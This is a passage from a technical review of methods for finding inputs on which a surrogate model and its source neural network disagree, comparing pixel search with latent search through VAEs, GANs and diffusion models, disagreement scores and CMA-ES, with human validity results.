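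At 0.52 seconds per counterexample, DFlare would find about 6,900 in an hour, which is within the range of DiffGAN's one-hour averages on MNIST. This comparison is rough because the computers and model pairs were different. DFlare stops after one counterexample per starting image, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. When they ran it repeatedly on the same images for an hour, the results were highly redundant. This limit would matter less with several thousand different starting images, although every counterexample would still be an altered copy of an image the tester already had. The generator mainly contributes new images, such as a digit in a handwriting style missing from the test set.

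Aghababaeyan and colleagues, citing Tian and colleagues, report that only 18 of 10,000 adversarial digits made two models disagree. This is not a reason to use a generator, because the attacks targeted a single model, and a close copy of that model may well make the same error. DFlare searches pixels too, but it scores the gap between the models, and it found a disagreement from every starting image. Ordinary test images also rarely make models disagree. Tian and colleagues list two MNIST networks that disagree with their own 8-bit versions on 9 and 5 of the 10,000 test images, though these may not be the models in the adversarial test.

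### Pixel gradients and invalid images

DeepXplore, an older tool, uses pixel gradients to change an image, both to make several networks trained on the same data disagree about it and to activate as many of their neurons as possible. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) examined images from DeepXplore and from DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, two tools for finding errors in a single classifier. Across four classifiers for MNIST and four for house-number photographs, an average of 42% of the images were invalid.

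A VAE, rather than people, judged whether images were valid. It rejected images to which it assigned too low a probability, with a cutoff chosen to separate MNIST digits from pictures of clothing, or house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. The average combines very different results. The VAE rejected everything DeepConcolic produced. It rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's digits when the tool covered up part of the image, but fewer than 1% under the "blackout" setting. The results also depended on which generative model was used. The VAE accepted more than half of DLFuzz's digits for every classifier, but PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. The 42% is therefore better read as a sign that earlier tools often produced invalid images than as a precise rate.

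Dola and colleagues then tried a method between raw-input and latent search. They kept DeepXplore's pixel-by-pixel search but added the VAE's probability to the score, so that the search would prefer images resembling the training data. If o(x) is DeepXplore's original score for an image x and p(x) is the probability from the VAE, the new search solves

maximize o(x) + λp(x) over inputs x

where λ sets the weight given to realism. The search can still change any pixel, so the generator's range does not limit it, but unrealistic changes lower the score.

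Starting from the same 200 images, DeepXplore alone found 1, 3, 3 and 29 valid tests for the four MNIST classifiers, while the combined method found 29, 54, 56 and 52. For house numbers, the combined method found about 1.6 times as many as DeepXplore. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, although it rose slightly for one house-number classifier. This comparison is better evidence about pixel gradients than the DRfuzz one because both versions use the same basic search. However, the same VAE guides the search and checks the results, so some of the improvement may come from images that pass the VAE's check but that a person would reject.

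This combination is worth trying before full latent search if the tester can already compute pixel gradients. It still requires a trained generative model, so it saves little preparation, but it lets the tester explore changes that the generator cannot reproduce exactly, such as fine texture that a VAE would blur.

### Pixel and VAE search with the same goal

SINVAD, a workshop paper by Kang and colleagues, compares pixel search and VAE search more directly, but mostly through examples. Both searches aimed for the same score on a measure of how unusual an image looks to an MNIST classifier. Each changed one number at a time and kept changes that brought the image closer to that score. They reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced something like static, while the VAE search produced a recognizable digit. This illustrates the benefit of searching through a generator but doesn't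 show how often the benefit occurs. The comparison also involves only one classifier, so it doesn't test disagreement between networks.

Kang and colleagues used SINVAD to search for disagreements between two house-number classifiers, but did not compare it with a pixel search. They showed a few of the images and suggested how a tester might use them. For example, if many of the counterexamples had gray backgrounds, one of the networks might have trouble with them. They called these results "far from conclusive".

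The later journal article, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, offers stronger evidence that the two kinds of search change different things. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) started from 100 real images in each of two datasets, one of digits and one of handwritten letters. From each image, they made one version with SINVAD and one with each of two standard pixel attacks. All three methods aimed for the point where a classifier was about to switch from the original class to a particular other class. People then rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each of the two classes. An image counted as more confusing the closer its two ratings were.

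SINVAD's images were more confusing than those from either attack, though the difference from the stronger attack was modest while still statistically significant. A random SINVAD image was more confusing than a random image from the stronger attack about 63% of the time for digits and 65% for letters, counting ties as half. The pixel attacks tended to move images toward the classifier's decision boundary while leaving the original character easy to read. SINVAD more often changed the character itself, so that a 7 began to look like a 9.

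This helps with realism but creates a different problem for surrogate tests. Suppose a source network calls an image a 7 and its surrogate calls it a 9. If people see an obvious 7, the surrogate has failed on an easy case. If people can't tell which it is, the disagreement still counts against fidelity, but users may care less about it because such digits are rare. A tester using latent search should therefore record the number of counterexamples and how clear each one is to people.

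### When raw-input search is the better choice

Some domains have no good generator. Training one takes a lot of data, and a hospital with only a few hundred scans of a rare condition may not have enough. Generators are also difficult to train on large, varied image collections. Kang and colleagues used an existing VAE for small versions of ImageNet photographs because training one can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics-card memory. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also suggest using existing generators for large datasets, and they note that DiffGAN cannot currently handle time series or inputs that combine several types of data.

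For tabular data, a tester can sometimes write down the rules that make an input valid. In the earlier loan example, taxes were always 0.4 times income, so raw-input search could vary income and recalculate taxes at every step. This rules out impossible applicants without the approximation errors of a learned generator. It is impractical for photographs because nobody can write out the rules that separate pictures of cats from other pixel patterns.

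Raw-input search is also useful when a generator exists but covers some kinds of input poorly. If the generator rarely produces night scenes and the tester has 50 real ones, mutating those 50 will at least test the models on inputs close to them.

The tester may want to study small changes to the input. A classifier on a phone must handle sensor noise, changes in brightness and image compression, and a surrogate that reacts differently to these would misrepresent the classifier's behavior. Tian and colleagues show two images of the digit 4 that the original network classifies correctly, while its compressed version classifies one as a 9 and the other as a 6. A generator trained on clean images may be unable to reproduce the noise that causes such a disagreement. Adding realistic noise directly to the pixels is simpler and tests the relevant change.

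Some testers need to know the worst-case disagreement, for instance because the surrogate will replace its source network in a security system. An attacker can submit images outside the generator's range, so finding only small disagreements in latent search gives no assurance about the worst case. Raw-input search may also miss the largest disagreement, but it can look among all the inputs an attacker could send.

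## Choosing the generator

For small, simple images such as handwritten digits, a VAE or a GAN works well in latent search and takes far less compute than a diffusion model. For photographs, VAEs are usually too blurry. A GAN produces photographs quickly, while a diffusion model can be a hundred or even a thousand times slower per image but often yields more usable ones. A generator trained on the same images as the surrogate tends to miss the kinds of image on which the surrogate was never trained to match the source.

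### Three generators on five tasks

Maryam and colleagues made the most direct comparison of generators, running the same search through a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. They looked for images that a single classifier gets wrong, not for disagreements between two models. They used MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas).

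The researchers made 100 starting images, or seeds, for each task and generator, and kept those that the classifier labeled as expected. A genetic algorithm then altered the latent vector behind each seed, using 25 vectors at a time for up to 250 rounds. Each image's score was the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The algorithm minimized this score and stopped at the first image with a negative score, which meant an error. The researchers ran every search with small initial steps and again with steps ten times as large.

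Two people from a pool of 364 recruited online then judged each misclassified image. An image counted as valid only if both placed it in the task's domain. Each cell in the table gives the large-step results for the VAE, the GAN and the diffusion model, in that order.

| Task | Usable seeds | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid and label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 99 / 87 | 99 / 96 / 87 | 73 / 67 / 35 | 36 / 42 / 12 |
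| SVHN | 66 / 84 / 95 | 66 / 83 / 95 | 26 / 30 / 22 | 8 / 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 69 / 87 | 39 / 69 / 87 | 12 / 22 / 54 | 4 / 5 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 / 85 / 87 | 14 / 85 / 87 | 14 / 71 / 82 | 9 / 23 / 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 / 99 / 73 | 25 / 99 / 73 | 20 / 86 / 73 | 15 / 44 / 63 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN produced 69 usable seeds, and the search turned all of them into misclassified images. The judges accepted 22 of these as valid, but only 5 still showed the class of the seed. The diffusion model started with 87 usable seeds and ended with 54 valid images, 37 of them label-preserving. That is about seven times the GAN's count. (The paper's text says up to 32 times, which doesn't match its own table.)

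The VAE's seeds were test images that it had encoded and reconstructed. Most of the photographs were lost at this step, before the search began, and the classifier recognized only 14 of 100 reconstructed teddy bears. The diffusion model did the worst of the generators on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest this is because Stable Diffusion, which was trained on color images, adapted poorly to grayscale.

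Some of these rankings are fragile. On house numbers, the GAN produced more label-preserving images than the diffusion model with large steps (15 to 4), but fewer with small steps (5 to 15).

The three generators differed in training and settings as well as type. The researchers trained the VAE and GAN only on the classifier's training set, but fine-tuned a pretrained Stable Diffusion model. They also lowered Stable Diffusion's guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the text prompt, from 3.5 for the seeds to 1.4 during the search. This alone could move an image away from its class, which may partly explain why small steps produced 44 misclassified digits with the diffusion model and only 4 with the VAE.

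### What carries over to a surrogate test

Label preservation matters less when the test compares two models. A single classifier's unexpected output is an error only if the image still shows the expected class. But if the search turns a teddy bear into something that people see as a dog, and the source network outputs "dog" while the surrogate outputs "teddy bear", the image is still a counterexample because the two models disagree.

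The number of valid images is therefore the better guide, and by that measure the GAN compares much better with the diffusion model on ImageNet. The GAN produced 71 valid teddy bears and the diffusion model 82, while for pizzas the counts were 86 and 73. On CIFAR-10 the diffusion model still has a clear lead.

Of the benchmark's results, the number of misclassified images applies least to searches for disagreements. With large steps, almost every search pushed an image across the classifier's decision boundary. Finding an image that falls between two models' boundaries should be harder, especially if the surrogate is a close copy. The share of valid images may apply better, since disagreements between similar models also tend to lie near a decision boundary, but the benchmark did not test this.

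The search would also need different seeds, namely images on which both models agree, because any seed on which they disagree is already a counterexample. *GIFTbench* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) released the benchmark as a tool that includes trained generators and accepts a user's own classifier. It still tests one classifier at a time, so a tester would have to replace the tool's score with a disagreement score.

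### What the search costs

The time to generate an image depends on the generator and the hardware, so those figures apply directly to surrogate tests. A search that uses its full budget generates 25 × 250 = 6,250 images per seed. On the benchmark's graphics card, an RTX 3090, BigGAN (the GAN used for ImageNet) took 20.68 milliseconds per image and Stable Diffusion took 1,945.77:

- BigGAN: 6,250 × 0.02068 s ≈ 129 s, or about 2 minutes per seed
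- Stable Diffusion: 6,250 × 1.94577 s ≈ 12,161 s, or about 3.4 hours per seed

For 100 seeds, this comes to 3.6 hours with BigGAN and 14 days with Stable Diffusion. The article on the tool describes diffusion as up to 10 times slower than the alternatives, but in the benchmark's timings it was 94 times slower than BigGAN on ImageNet and about 1,100 times slower than the smaller GAN used on CIFAR-10.

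The benchmark's searches usually took less time than this because they stopped at the first error. With large steps on CIFAR-10, they lasted 26 rounds on average with the GAN and 14 with the diffusion model. Based on these averages, generating images for all the searches took about 80 seconds with the GAN (3.5 seconds per valid image) and about 16 hours with the diffusion model (18 minutes per valid image).

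A tester could therefore make up for the GAN's lower share of valid images by running many more seeds. But people would have to judge about three GAN images to find each valid one, compared with 1.6 diffusion images, and their time may cost more than the computer's. Extra seeds also help only if the GAN keeps producing new kinds of image. Maryam and colleagues did not measure variety, so their benchmark doesn't show how soon the GAN's images would start to repeat.

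Early stopping won't save time for a tester who wants many counterexamples from each seed, because the search has to continue after the first disagreement and may use the full budget.

Training time can change the speed comparison for large photographs. The benchmark lists 15 days of training for BigGAN and 42 hours for the ImageNet VAE. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took 30 minutes, although it covered only two classes. A tester who had to train BigGAN first would need to run about 108 full-budget seeds before its speed made up for the training time. For small images, the CIFAR-10 GAN took 450 minutes to train and Stable Diffusion took 362 to fine-tune, so the GAN would be ahead after one full-budget seed.

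### Newer diffusion, flow and GAN models

A tester can use a diffusion model smaller than Stable Diffusion. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained a VAE, two diffusion models and a flow-matching model from scratch on six image datasets. Flow matching is a method related to diffusion that learns to carry noise to images along simple paths. They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that another network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID means a closer match. On CIFAR-10, the VAE had an FID of 113.9, and the other three models had FIDs of 11.0 or lower.

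These smaller models still need many steps per image. Kua and Song used 50 for flow matching and 250 and 500 for the diffusion models, while the VAE needs a single pass. Some recent generators need far fewer steps than diffusion models. For example, *DiffusionBench* (2026), a comparison of ImageNet generators, includes MeanFlow, which runs its network only twice per image. Its FID was 5.40, compared with 1.37 for the best model. If that loss of quality is acceptable, such a generator could remove much of the extra computation that diffusion requires. *DiffusionBench* did not cover classifier testing, so it doesn't show how many valid counterexamples such a model would yield.

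Testers can also save time by generating fewer images. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) kept a recent diffusion model fixed and used gradients from the classifier to adjust an auxiliary network that steers it. This closely resembles latent search, but it changes the auxiliary network's weights instead of the latent vector. They compared the method on ImageNet with Mimicry, which searches the latent space of a GAN, and with the Stable Diffusion search from the earlier benchmark.

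The new method evaluated the classifier 17 to 25 times per test image, compared with about 2,500 times for Mimicry. It took 64 to 98 seconds, depending on the classifier, while Mimicry took 109 to 121 and the Stable Diffusion search took 190 to 213. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry's search would take about 19 minutes if it ran on their diffusion model. Most of the saving therefore comes from using gradients, which a decision-tree surrogate does not provide.

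Human raters judged that 79% of the new method's images kept their original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for the Stable Diffusion search. This is weak evidence about the generators because the search methods also differed. There were only 20 raters, their agreement was modest, and they saw four images from the Stable Diffusion search.

Some newer GANs have a setting called truncation that trades variety for realism by pulling latent vectors toward their average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried it with StyleGAN2 on small images. Without truncation, people accepted 11 of 25 MNIST images as valid. Moving each vector 40% of the way to the average raised that to 20, but a measure of how much the images differed visually fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted 23 of 25 images without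 truncation, so there was little to gain. A tester could use truncation when a GAN produces too many invalid images, but strong truncation may exclude the unusual inputs that the search is meant to find.

### Class conditioning and latent size

A class-conditional generator takes a class label along with the latent vector, so the tester can search every class separately, including those that random sampling would rarely produce. Speth, Jasper and colleagues did this with a conditional VAE in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search* (2025). They found errors in every class of MNIST and of GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, and were up to 75 times as successful as random latent sampling.

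Conditioning a generator on a class label doesn't guarantee the class of the finished image. The CIFAR-10 GAN in the benchmark was conditional, yet only 5 of its 22 valid images still showed the seed's class. Conditioning also requires labeled training data and may make images between two classes less common, and models often disagree on those images. Since a disagreement search needs no expected label, an unconditional generator is a reasonable choice when labels are scarce.

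Some search methods depend on conditioning. Mimicry, for example, mixes an image's latent vector with one from another class. Weissl and colleagues used it to try to change attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of faces, but their generator could not target those attributes, and Mimicry changed the classifier's decision in only 1% of cases.

The latent vector's length affects which images the search can reach. In the benchmark, the GANs used 100 or 128 numbers and the VAEs 400 to 1,024, while Stable Diffusion always used 16,384, even for digits with only 784 pixels. A longer vector may represent details that a shorter one cannot, but it also gives the search more directions to explore and more ways to produce strange images. The longer vectors did not obviously slow the search, since the diffusion model needed the fewest rounds on both digit datasets and on CIFAR-10. But the generators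 also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length.

When training a VAE, a tester can check whether the latent vector is long enough by encoding and rebuilding real images that the VAE has not seen. If the source network often labels the rebuilt image differently from the original, the VAE is losing information that affects the comparison. A longer vector or a different design may help. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses a VQ-VAE, which builds its latent representation from a fixed set of learned codes. A VQ-VAE works better on complex images, but the tester must search over combinations of codes instead of making arbitrarily small changes to a latent vector.

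### What data to train the generator on

The source network's own training data are relevant to the task and often already at hand, so they are an obvious choice for training the generator. However, people often fit the surrogate to the same data. Suppose they fit a surrogate of a traffic-sign classifier to 50,000 daylight photographs. Those photographs don't constrain the surrogate to match the network at night, so disagreements are especially likely there. A generator trained on the same photographs will hardly ever produce a night scene, so the search misses the region where the surrogate is least constrained.

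Adding a few night scenes may not be enough. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs showed night, even a perfect generator would produce only one night scene per 1,000 random images, and real generators can do worse. Kua and Song cite earlier work in which generators omitted rare kinds of CIFAR-10 image.

A generator trained on the same data as the models can still produce images that are new to them. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained GANs on classifiers' training sets and used each classifier's accuracy on the generated images to predict its test accuracy. The predictions explained about 80% of the variation in test accuracy between classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet. In the internal features of well-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the generated images were also closer to the test set than to the training set.

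So these GANs did more than copy their training images. But the test sets contained the same kinds of image as the training sets, so the result doesn't show that a GAN can produce kinds of image missing from both. A surrogate test that uses such a generator is better understood as an extension of the ordinary test set.

Held-out data help if they contain something the surrogate's data lack, such as photographs from another city or season. A random split of one collection gives the generator new examples, but the same kinds of image are still missing. Held-out sets, such as the test images used for DiffGAN, are also often small, so the tester may need to add altered copies. The tester should also keep some real images out of the generator's training to check the results later.

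Generators trained on broad web data can produce inputs that are missing from the surrogate's data. For example, the tester can ask a text-to-image model for a traffic sign at night even if the surrogate's data contain none. Fine-tuning then brings the images closer to the task. *RBT4DNN* (2025) fine-tunes Flux, a newer text-to-image model, by training a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning only on daylight scenes may make night scenes harder to produce, so the tester should check that the model can still generate them.

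A web-trained generator may also produce images that the source network would never receive in use, such as a road sign drawn as a cartoon. The tester may not need to generate images if they can search the web data directly. Kua and Song cite studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data matched or beat its synthetic images for training classifiers. Those studies did not test surrogates, but running both models on retrieved night photographs would be an easy first check, and any disagreement would be on a real image.

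## Searching the latent space of a GAN or VAE

Once a generator is ready, the tester must choose a disagreement score and a way to move through the latent space. Most scores measure the distance between the two models' outputs. Such a score can rank an image that both models label the same above one they label differently, so the program should also compare the labels directly. If both models have useful gradients, gradient search usually needs the fewest images. If either model is a decision tree or rule list, which has no useful gradients, evolutionary search is the simplest alternative.

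### Scoring disagreement

Suppose a source network f and a surrogate g each output probabilities for two classes, A and B. On one image, f outputs (0.55, 0.45) and g outputs (0.45, 0.55), so f predicts A and g predicts B. On a second image, f outputs (0.95, 0.05) and g outputs (0.60, 0.40), so both predict A. If the test compares only predicted labels, the first image is a counterexample and the second is not.

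The table compares five scores on these images, using natural logarithms. The two-target loss assigns each model a different class, here class A to f and class B to g, and falls as each model becomes more confident in its assigned class.

| Score | First image (labels differ) | Second image (labels agree) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, √Σ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² | 0.141 | 0.495 | Second |
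| KL divergence, Σ fᵢ log(fᵢ/gᵢ) | 0.020 | 0.333 | Second |
| Difference in one class, \|f(A) − g(A)\| | 0.10 | 0.35 | Second |
| Two-target loss, −log f(A) − log g(B) (lower is better) | 1.196 | 0.968 | Second |
| Euclidean distance, plus 1 if labels differ | 1.141 | 0.495 | First |

Only the score with the bonus ranks the counterexample first. The two-target loss favors the second image, even though it uses a different target label for each model. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the product f(A) × g(B), which is higher for the second image (0.38) than for the first (0.3025) because f's high confidence in A makes up for g's failure to predict B.

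The other rankings make sense if the tester cares about confidence, because someone who reads the surrogate's 60% as the network's own estimate would be badly misled on the second image but hardly at all on the first.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the score with the bonus in DiffGAN. A bonus of 1 is just large enough to rank every label disagreement above every agreement. If both models choose the same label, with probabilities p and q, the squared distance between their outputs is at most p + q − 2pq. This equals 1 − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is always below 1.

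No fixed bonus would do this for KL divergence, which has no upper limit. If f outputs (0.6, 0.4) and g outputs (0.999999, 0.000001), the labels agree but the divergence is about 4.9. Decision trees often cause this problem, because a leaf that received training examples of only one class gives every other class a probability of zero. The KL divergence and the two-target loss can then be infinite. The tester can avoid this by giving every class a small minimum probability.

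A different solution comes from research on human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that different neural networks classify differently, so that people's answers could show which network is the better model of human recognition. For networks that divide a total probability of 1 among the classes, their score is

min{f(A), g(B)}

This gives 0.55 for the first image and 0.40 for the second, so it ranks the counterexample first without a bonus. The value depends only on the less successful model, so the other model's confidence cannot raise it. With two classes, the value is above 0.5 exactly when f's label is A and g's is B.

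With more classes, a score above 0.5 still guarantees different labels, but lower scores are ambiguous. If f outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and g outputs (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the labels differ and the score is 0.40. If f outputs (0.95, 0.05, 0) and g outputs (0.55, 0.45, 0), the labels agree and the score is 0.45. The search therefore still has to compare the top labels directly.

A label bonus can't guide a gradient search, because it is constant except where a label changes. A plain minimum is also awkward, since its gradient depends only on the lower of the two terms. Golan and colleagues optimized a smooth version of the minimum that responds to all the terms, and sharpened it in three stages until it depended almost entirely on the lowest. A tester can guide the search with any smooth score in this way, and use the label check to choose which images to save.

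### Searching with gradients

If the generator and both models are differentiable, one backward pass gives the gradient for the whole latent vector, whatever its length. Without a backward pass, the tester can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each number in the vector slightly and scoring the resulting images. This takes two images per number, so a latent vector of 100 numbers needs 200 images, far fewer than the 1,568 needed for the pixels of a 28 × 28 digit.

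Golan and colleagues estimated gradients this way in their MNIST experiment, where one of the nine classifiers had no usable gradient formula. They searched pixels directly, starting from random noise. They began with changes as large as the full brightness range and halved them whenever the search stalled, down to 1/256 of that range. Large changes give a less precise gradient but step over small bumps in the score. Even for the differentiable MNIST classifiers, this method got stuck at poor solutions less often than exact gradients did. On CIFAR-10, exact gradients rarely got stuck, so the benefit depends on the models.

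The images from these searches show why a generator is useful. When Golan and colleagues compared two ordinary classifiers, the resulting image was usually unrecognizable to people, although one network confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7. A classifier that had also trained on pictures of things other than digits still found digits in such images. But some of the MNIST classifiers modeled what each digit looks like, and when the pair included one of these, the image was almost always a readable digit. That classifier in effect kept the search to realistic images, which the pixel search did not do on its own. A decision tree would not do this either, so a tester comparing a tree with an ordinary network needs something else that does, such as a generator.

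A gradient search follows one path and stops when no small change improves the score, so rerunning it from a nearby start may produce much the same image. *Exploring Generative Adversarial Networks for Text-to-Image Generation with Evolution Strategies* (2022) searched BigGAN's latent space for images matching a text, once with Adam (a standard gradient method) and once with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method described below. CMA-ES produced more varied images, and the two methods explored regions that did not overlap. Disagreements between classifiers may not show the same pattern, but a tester with time for both methods has some reason to run both.

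### When the surrogate has no gradient

The gradient of a decision tree is zero within each leaf, and a rule list has the same problem wherever a single rule applies. At the boundary between two leaves or rules, the gradient is undefined.

Suppose the latent vector is a single number z, and the surrogate g gives class B a probability of 0.1 when z is below 1.3 and 0.8 when z is above it. At z = 0, the gradient of g is zero, so it can't guide a search for an image that g labels B. The search follows only the gradient of the source network f, which may lead away from 1.3.

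An evolutionary search instead draws several candidates around the current point and scores them all. If it draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 9.7% fall above 1.3, so a batch of 22 has an 89% chance of containing at least one candidate above 1.3. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same batch size, the chance is only about 1 in 6,000. The candidates must therefore be spread widely enough to reach the next leaf, at least early in the search.

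If the tester has the source network's gradients, they can also search a tree one leaf at a time. Within a leaf, g's label doesn't change, so the search only has to change f's label without leaving the leaf. The tester starts from an image that both models label A and follows f's gradient, through the generator, toward B. Each leaf corresponds to a short list of conditions, such as "feature 12 is below 0.4", and a penalty for breaking them keeps the image inside. If f's label changes while the conditions still hold, the image is a counterexample. The tree's features must be differentiable functions of the image, and the tester has to repeat the search for each leaf, which is practical for a tree small enough to read.

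Evolutionary search needs only the models' outputs, so it can also test a network accessed through an online service if the service returns probabilities or at least labels. The score can also come from a process that has no formula. *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (2018) describes a search for video-game levels over latent vectors of 32 numbers, in which some of the scores came from artificial players attempting each level.

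The simplest version of the search keeps one latent vector, changes it at random and accepts the change if the score improves. *EvolGAN* (2020) uses this kind of method to improve the quality of a GAN's image while keeping it close to the original. Other methods keep a population of latent vectors. Byun and colleagues used particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate's movement depends partly on its own course and partly on the group's. DiffGAN recombines its candidates.

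### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a distribution of candidates instead of a fixed list. In each round, or generation, it draws λ new latent vectors from a normal distribution:

z = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the center of the distribution and σ is the overall step size. The covariance matrix C determines the shape of the cloud of candidates, which can be long in some directions and narrow in others. The algorithm then ranks the candidates by score and moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, typically about half, with the most weight on the highest-ranked (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*).

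It also updates C to make steps like the recent successful ones more likely. CMA-ES sets σ by tracking the center's recent moves (*Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES*, 2014). σ grows if these moves keep pointing the same way, because the steps have been too short, and shrinks if the moves cancel out.

Hansen notes that randomized search of this kind handles sudden jumps in the score well, such as those a tree produces. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, so changing their scores without changing their order has no effect. The two-target loss and the product f(A) × g(B) therefore lead to identical searches, and adding a label bonus of 1,000 to the Euclidean distance would have no more effect than adding a bonus of 1.

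Learning the shape of the cloud matters because some latent directions change the image far more than others. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) measured how quickly the image changes along different latent directions in several GANs, using an image distance that approximates human judgments. Within a single GAN, the fastest and slowest directions differed by 5 to 10 orders of magnitude in squared image distance. In BigGAN, the fastest directions changed which way an animal's head pointed, how close it was or how large it was. Slower directions changed the background or shading, and more than half of the people they tested saw no change along the slowest.

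CMA-ES learns the useful directions by trial and error. For 130 variables, its covariance matrix C has 8,515 distinct entries, so a search that tries a few thousand candidates can learn it only roughly. Wang and Ponce found that the fast directions are similar throughout a GAN's latent space, so a tester could compute them once and reuse them in every search. They report that this makes latent optimization more efficient. Dropping the slow directions altogether would be risky, though, because two models might disagree over the shading or texture that those directions control.

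CMA-ES also outperformed single-candidate search in one early comparison. *Evolution of Images with Diversity and Constraints Using a Generator Network* (2018) gave both methods 80,000 trials to push simple features of a generated face, such as its hue, to extremes. CMA-ES reached more extreme values and took 80 minutes, while single-candidate search took 240.

### Starts, limits and repeats

Most searches start from latent vectors drawn at random from the distribution used to train the generator. With a VAE, the tester can also start near an encoded real image, as Kang and colleagues did with SINVAD. Either way, it is better to search from several starting points, because a single failed search may have stopped at a poor local optimum, and the tester can't tell this from the result. Golan and colleagues restarted from new noise whenever an image scored below 0.85, up to five attempts in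 all.

A search that pursues only disagreement can drift to latent vectors that the generator handles badly. The researchers behind the face experiment had first assumed that any latent vector would produce something like a face. They then tested three ways to keep the images realistic:

- limiting how far CMA-ES could change the vector;
- discarding images that fell below a realism threshold;
- adding the discriminator's rating to the score.

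The third worked best, and discarding images stopped CMA-ES from making progress, probably because it learns by ranking candidates. It can't tell which of two discarded images was closer to being acceptable, but it can if they receive lower scores instead. A tester using CMA-ES should therefore include realism in the score during the search and apply strict filters afterwards. With a VAE, which has no discriminator, a penalty on unusual latent vectors can serve the same purpose.

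Searches also tend to return to the same weakness. Byun and colleagues rejected a new failure if its latent vector lay within a set distance of an earlier one for the same class, on the assumption that different vectors give different images. Wang and Ponce's measurements suggest that this is unsafe for a GAN, because two vectors can be far apart along the slow directions and still produce nearly the same picture. It is better to compare the images themselves, as DiffGAN does, or features that another network extracts from them:

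score(z) = disagreement(z) − ρ · (similarity of G(z) to the closest earlier counterexample)

A larger ρ produces more variety at the cost of weaker disagreements.

A tester with several candidate surrogates could score a whole set of images at once. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) does this to compare models of how people judge faces. It treats each model in turn as the correct one and chooses a set of StyleGAN3 faces on which that model's predictions would be easy to tell apart from every other model's.

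### A full search on ImageNet classifiers

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) combined most of these elements to search for photograph-like images on which large classifiers disagree. They compared ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, four networks already trained to resist small adversarial changes. The networks correctly classified between 71.0% and 79.7% of a sample of unaltered ImageNet photographs. The researchers searched for disagreements within each of the six possible pairs of networks.

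The generator was BigGAN, which takes 128 noise values and a code of 1,000 numbers specifying the class. The search had 130 variables, which were the 128 noise values and two scores that set how much of each network's target class to mix into the class code. Every other class in the code was set to zero. For example, one network's target might be "lion" and the other's "race car". The two scores started equal, so each search began from an even blend of the two classes.

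To keep the noise plausible, the researchers scaled any noise vector longer than 11.5 back to that length. This limit is just above the typical length of random vectors with this many dimensions, which is about 11.3. The cap doesn't affect unusually short vectors.

CMA-ES minimized the two-target loss. It drew 22 candidates per generation for up to 500 generations, so one run could generate 11,000 images. The researchers chose eight ImageNet classes, which give 56 ordered pairs of targets, and ran each search from eight random starts:

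6 pairs of networks × 56 pairs of targets × 8 starts = 2,688 runs

If every run had used its full budget, the runs would have generated about 30 million images in total. At the speed Maryam and colleagues measured for BigGAN, this would take one graphics card about a week, excluding the time to run the classifiers. This is only a rough estimate because they may have measured a different version of BigGAN.

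The researchers kept one image from each run, the one generated from the final center of the distribution. An image was eligible if each network gave its own target a higher probability than the other network's target. They ranked the eligible images by min{f(A), g(B)} and kept the best three for each combination of networks and targets. Using one score to steer the search and another to select images avoids the problem in the two-image example, where the loss was lower for an image on which both labels agreed. The 2,688 runs supplied 991 of the 1,008 images needed, and extra runs supplied the rest.

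The eligibility rule is weaker than requiring the two networks' top labels to differ. Suppose both networks give "tabby cat" a probability of 0.6, but f gives 0.3 to "lion" and 0.1 to "race car", while g gives 0.1 to "lion" and 0.3 to "race car". The image passes, although both networks label it a tabby cat. Ranking by the minimum makes such images less likely to survive, but a tester who wants strict counterexamples needs to compare the networks' top labels among all 1,000 classes.

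### What people saw in the images

Reznik and colleagues then showed the images to 60 people. Ten people judged each image, choosing between the two target classes and rating their choice as certain, hesitating or a guess.

Each network matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices on the images designed to separate it from another network. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer much more often, 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Counting only the answers that people called certain hardly changed the networks' results, which ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%.

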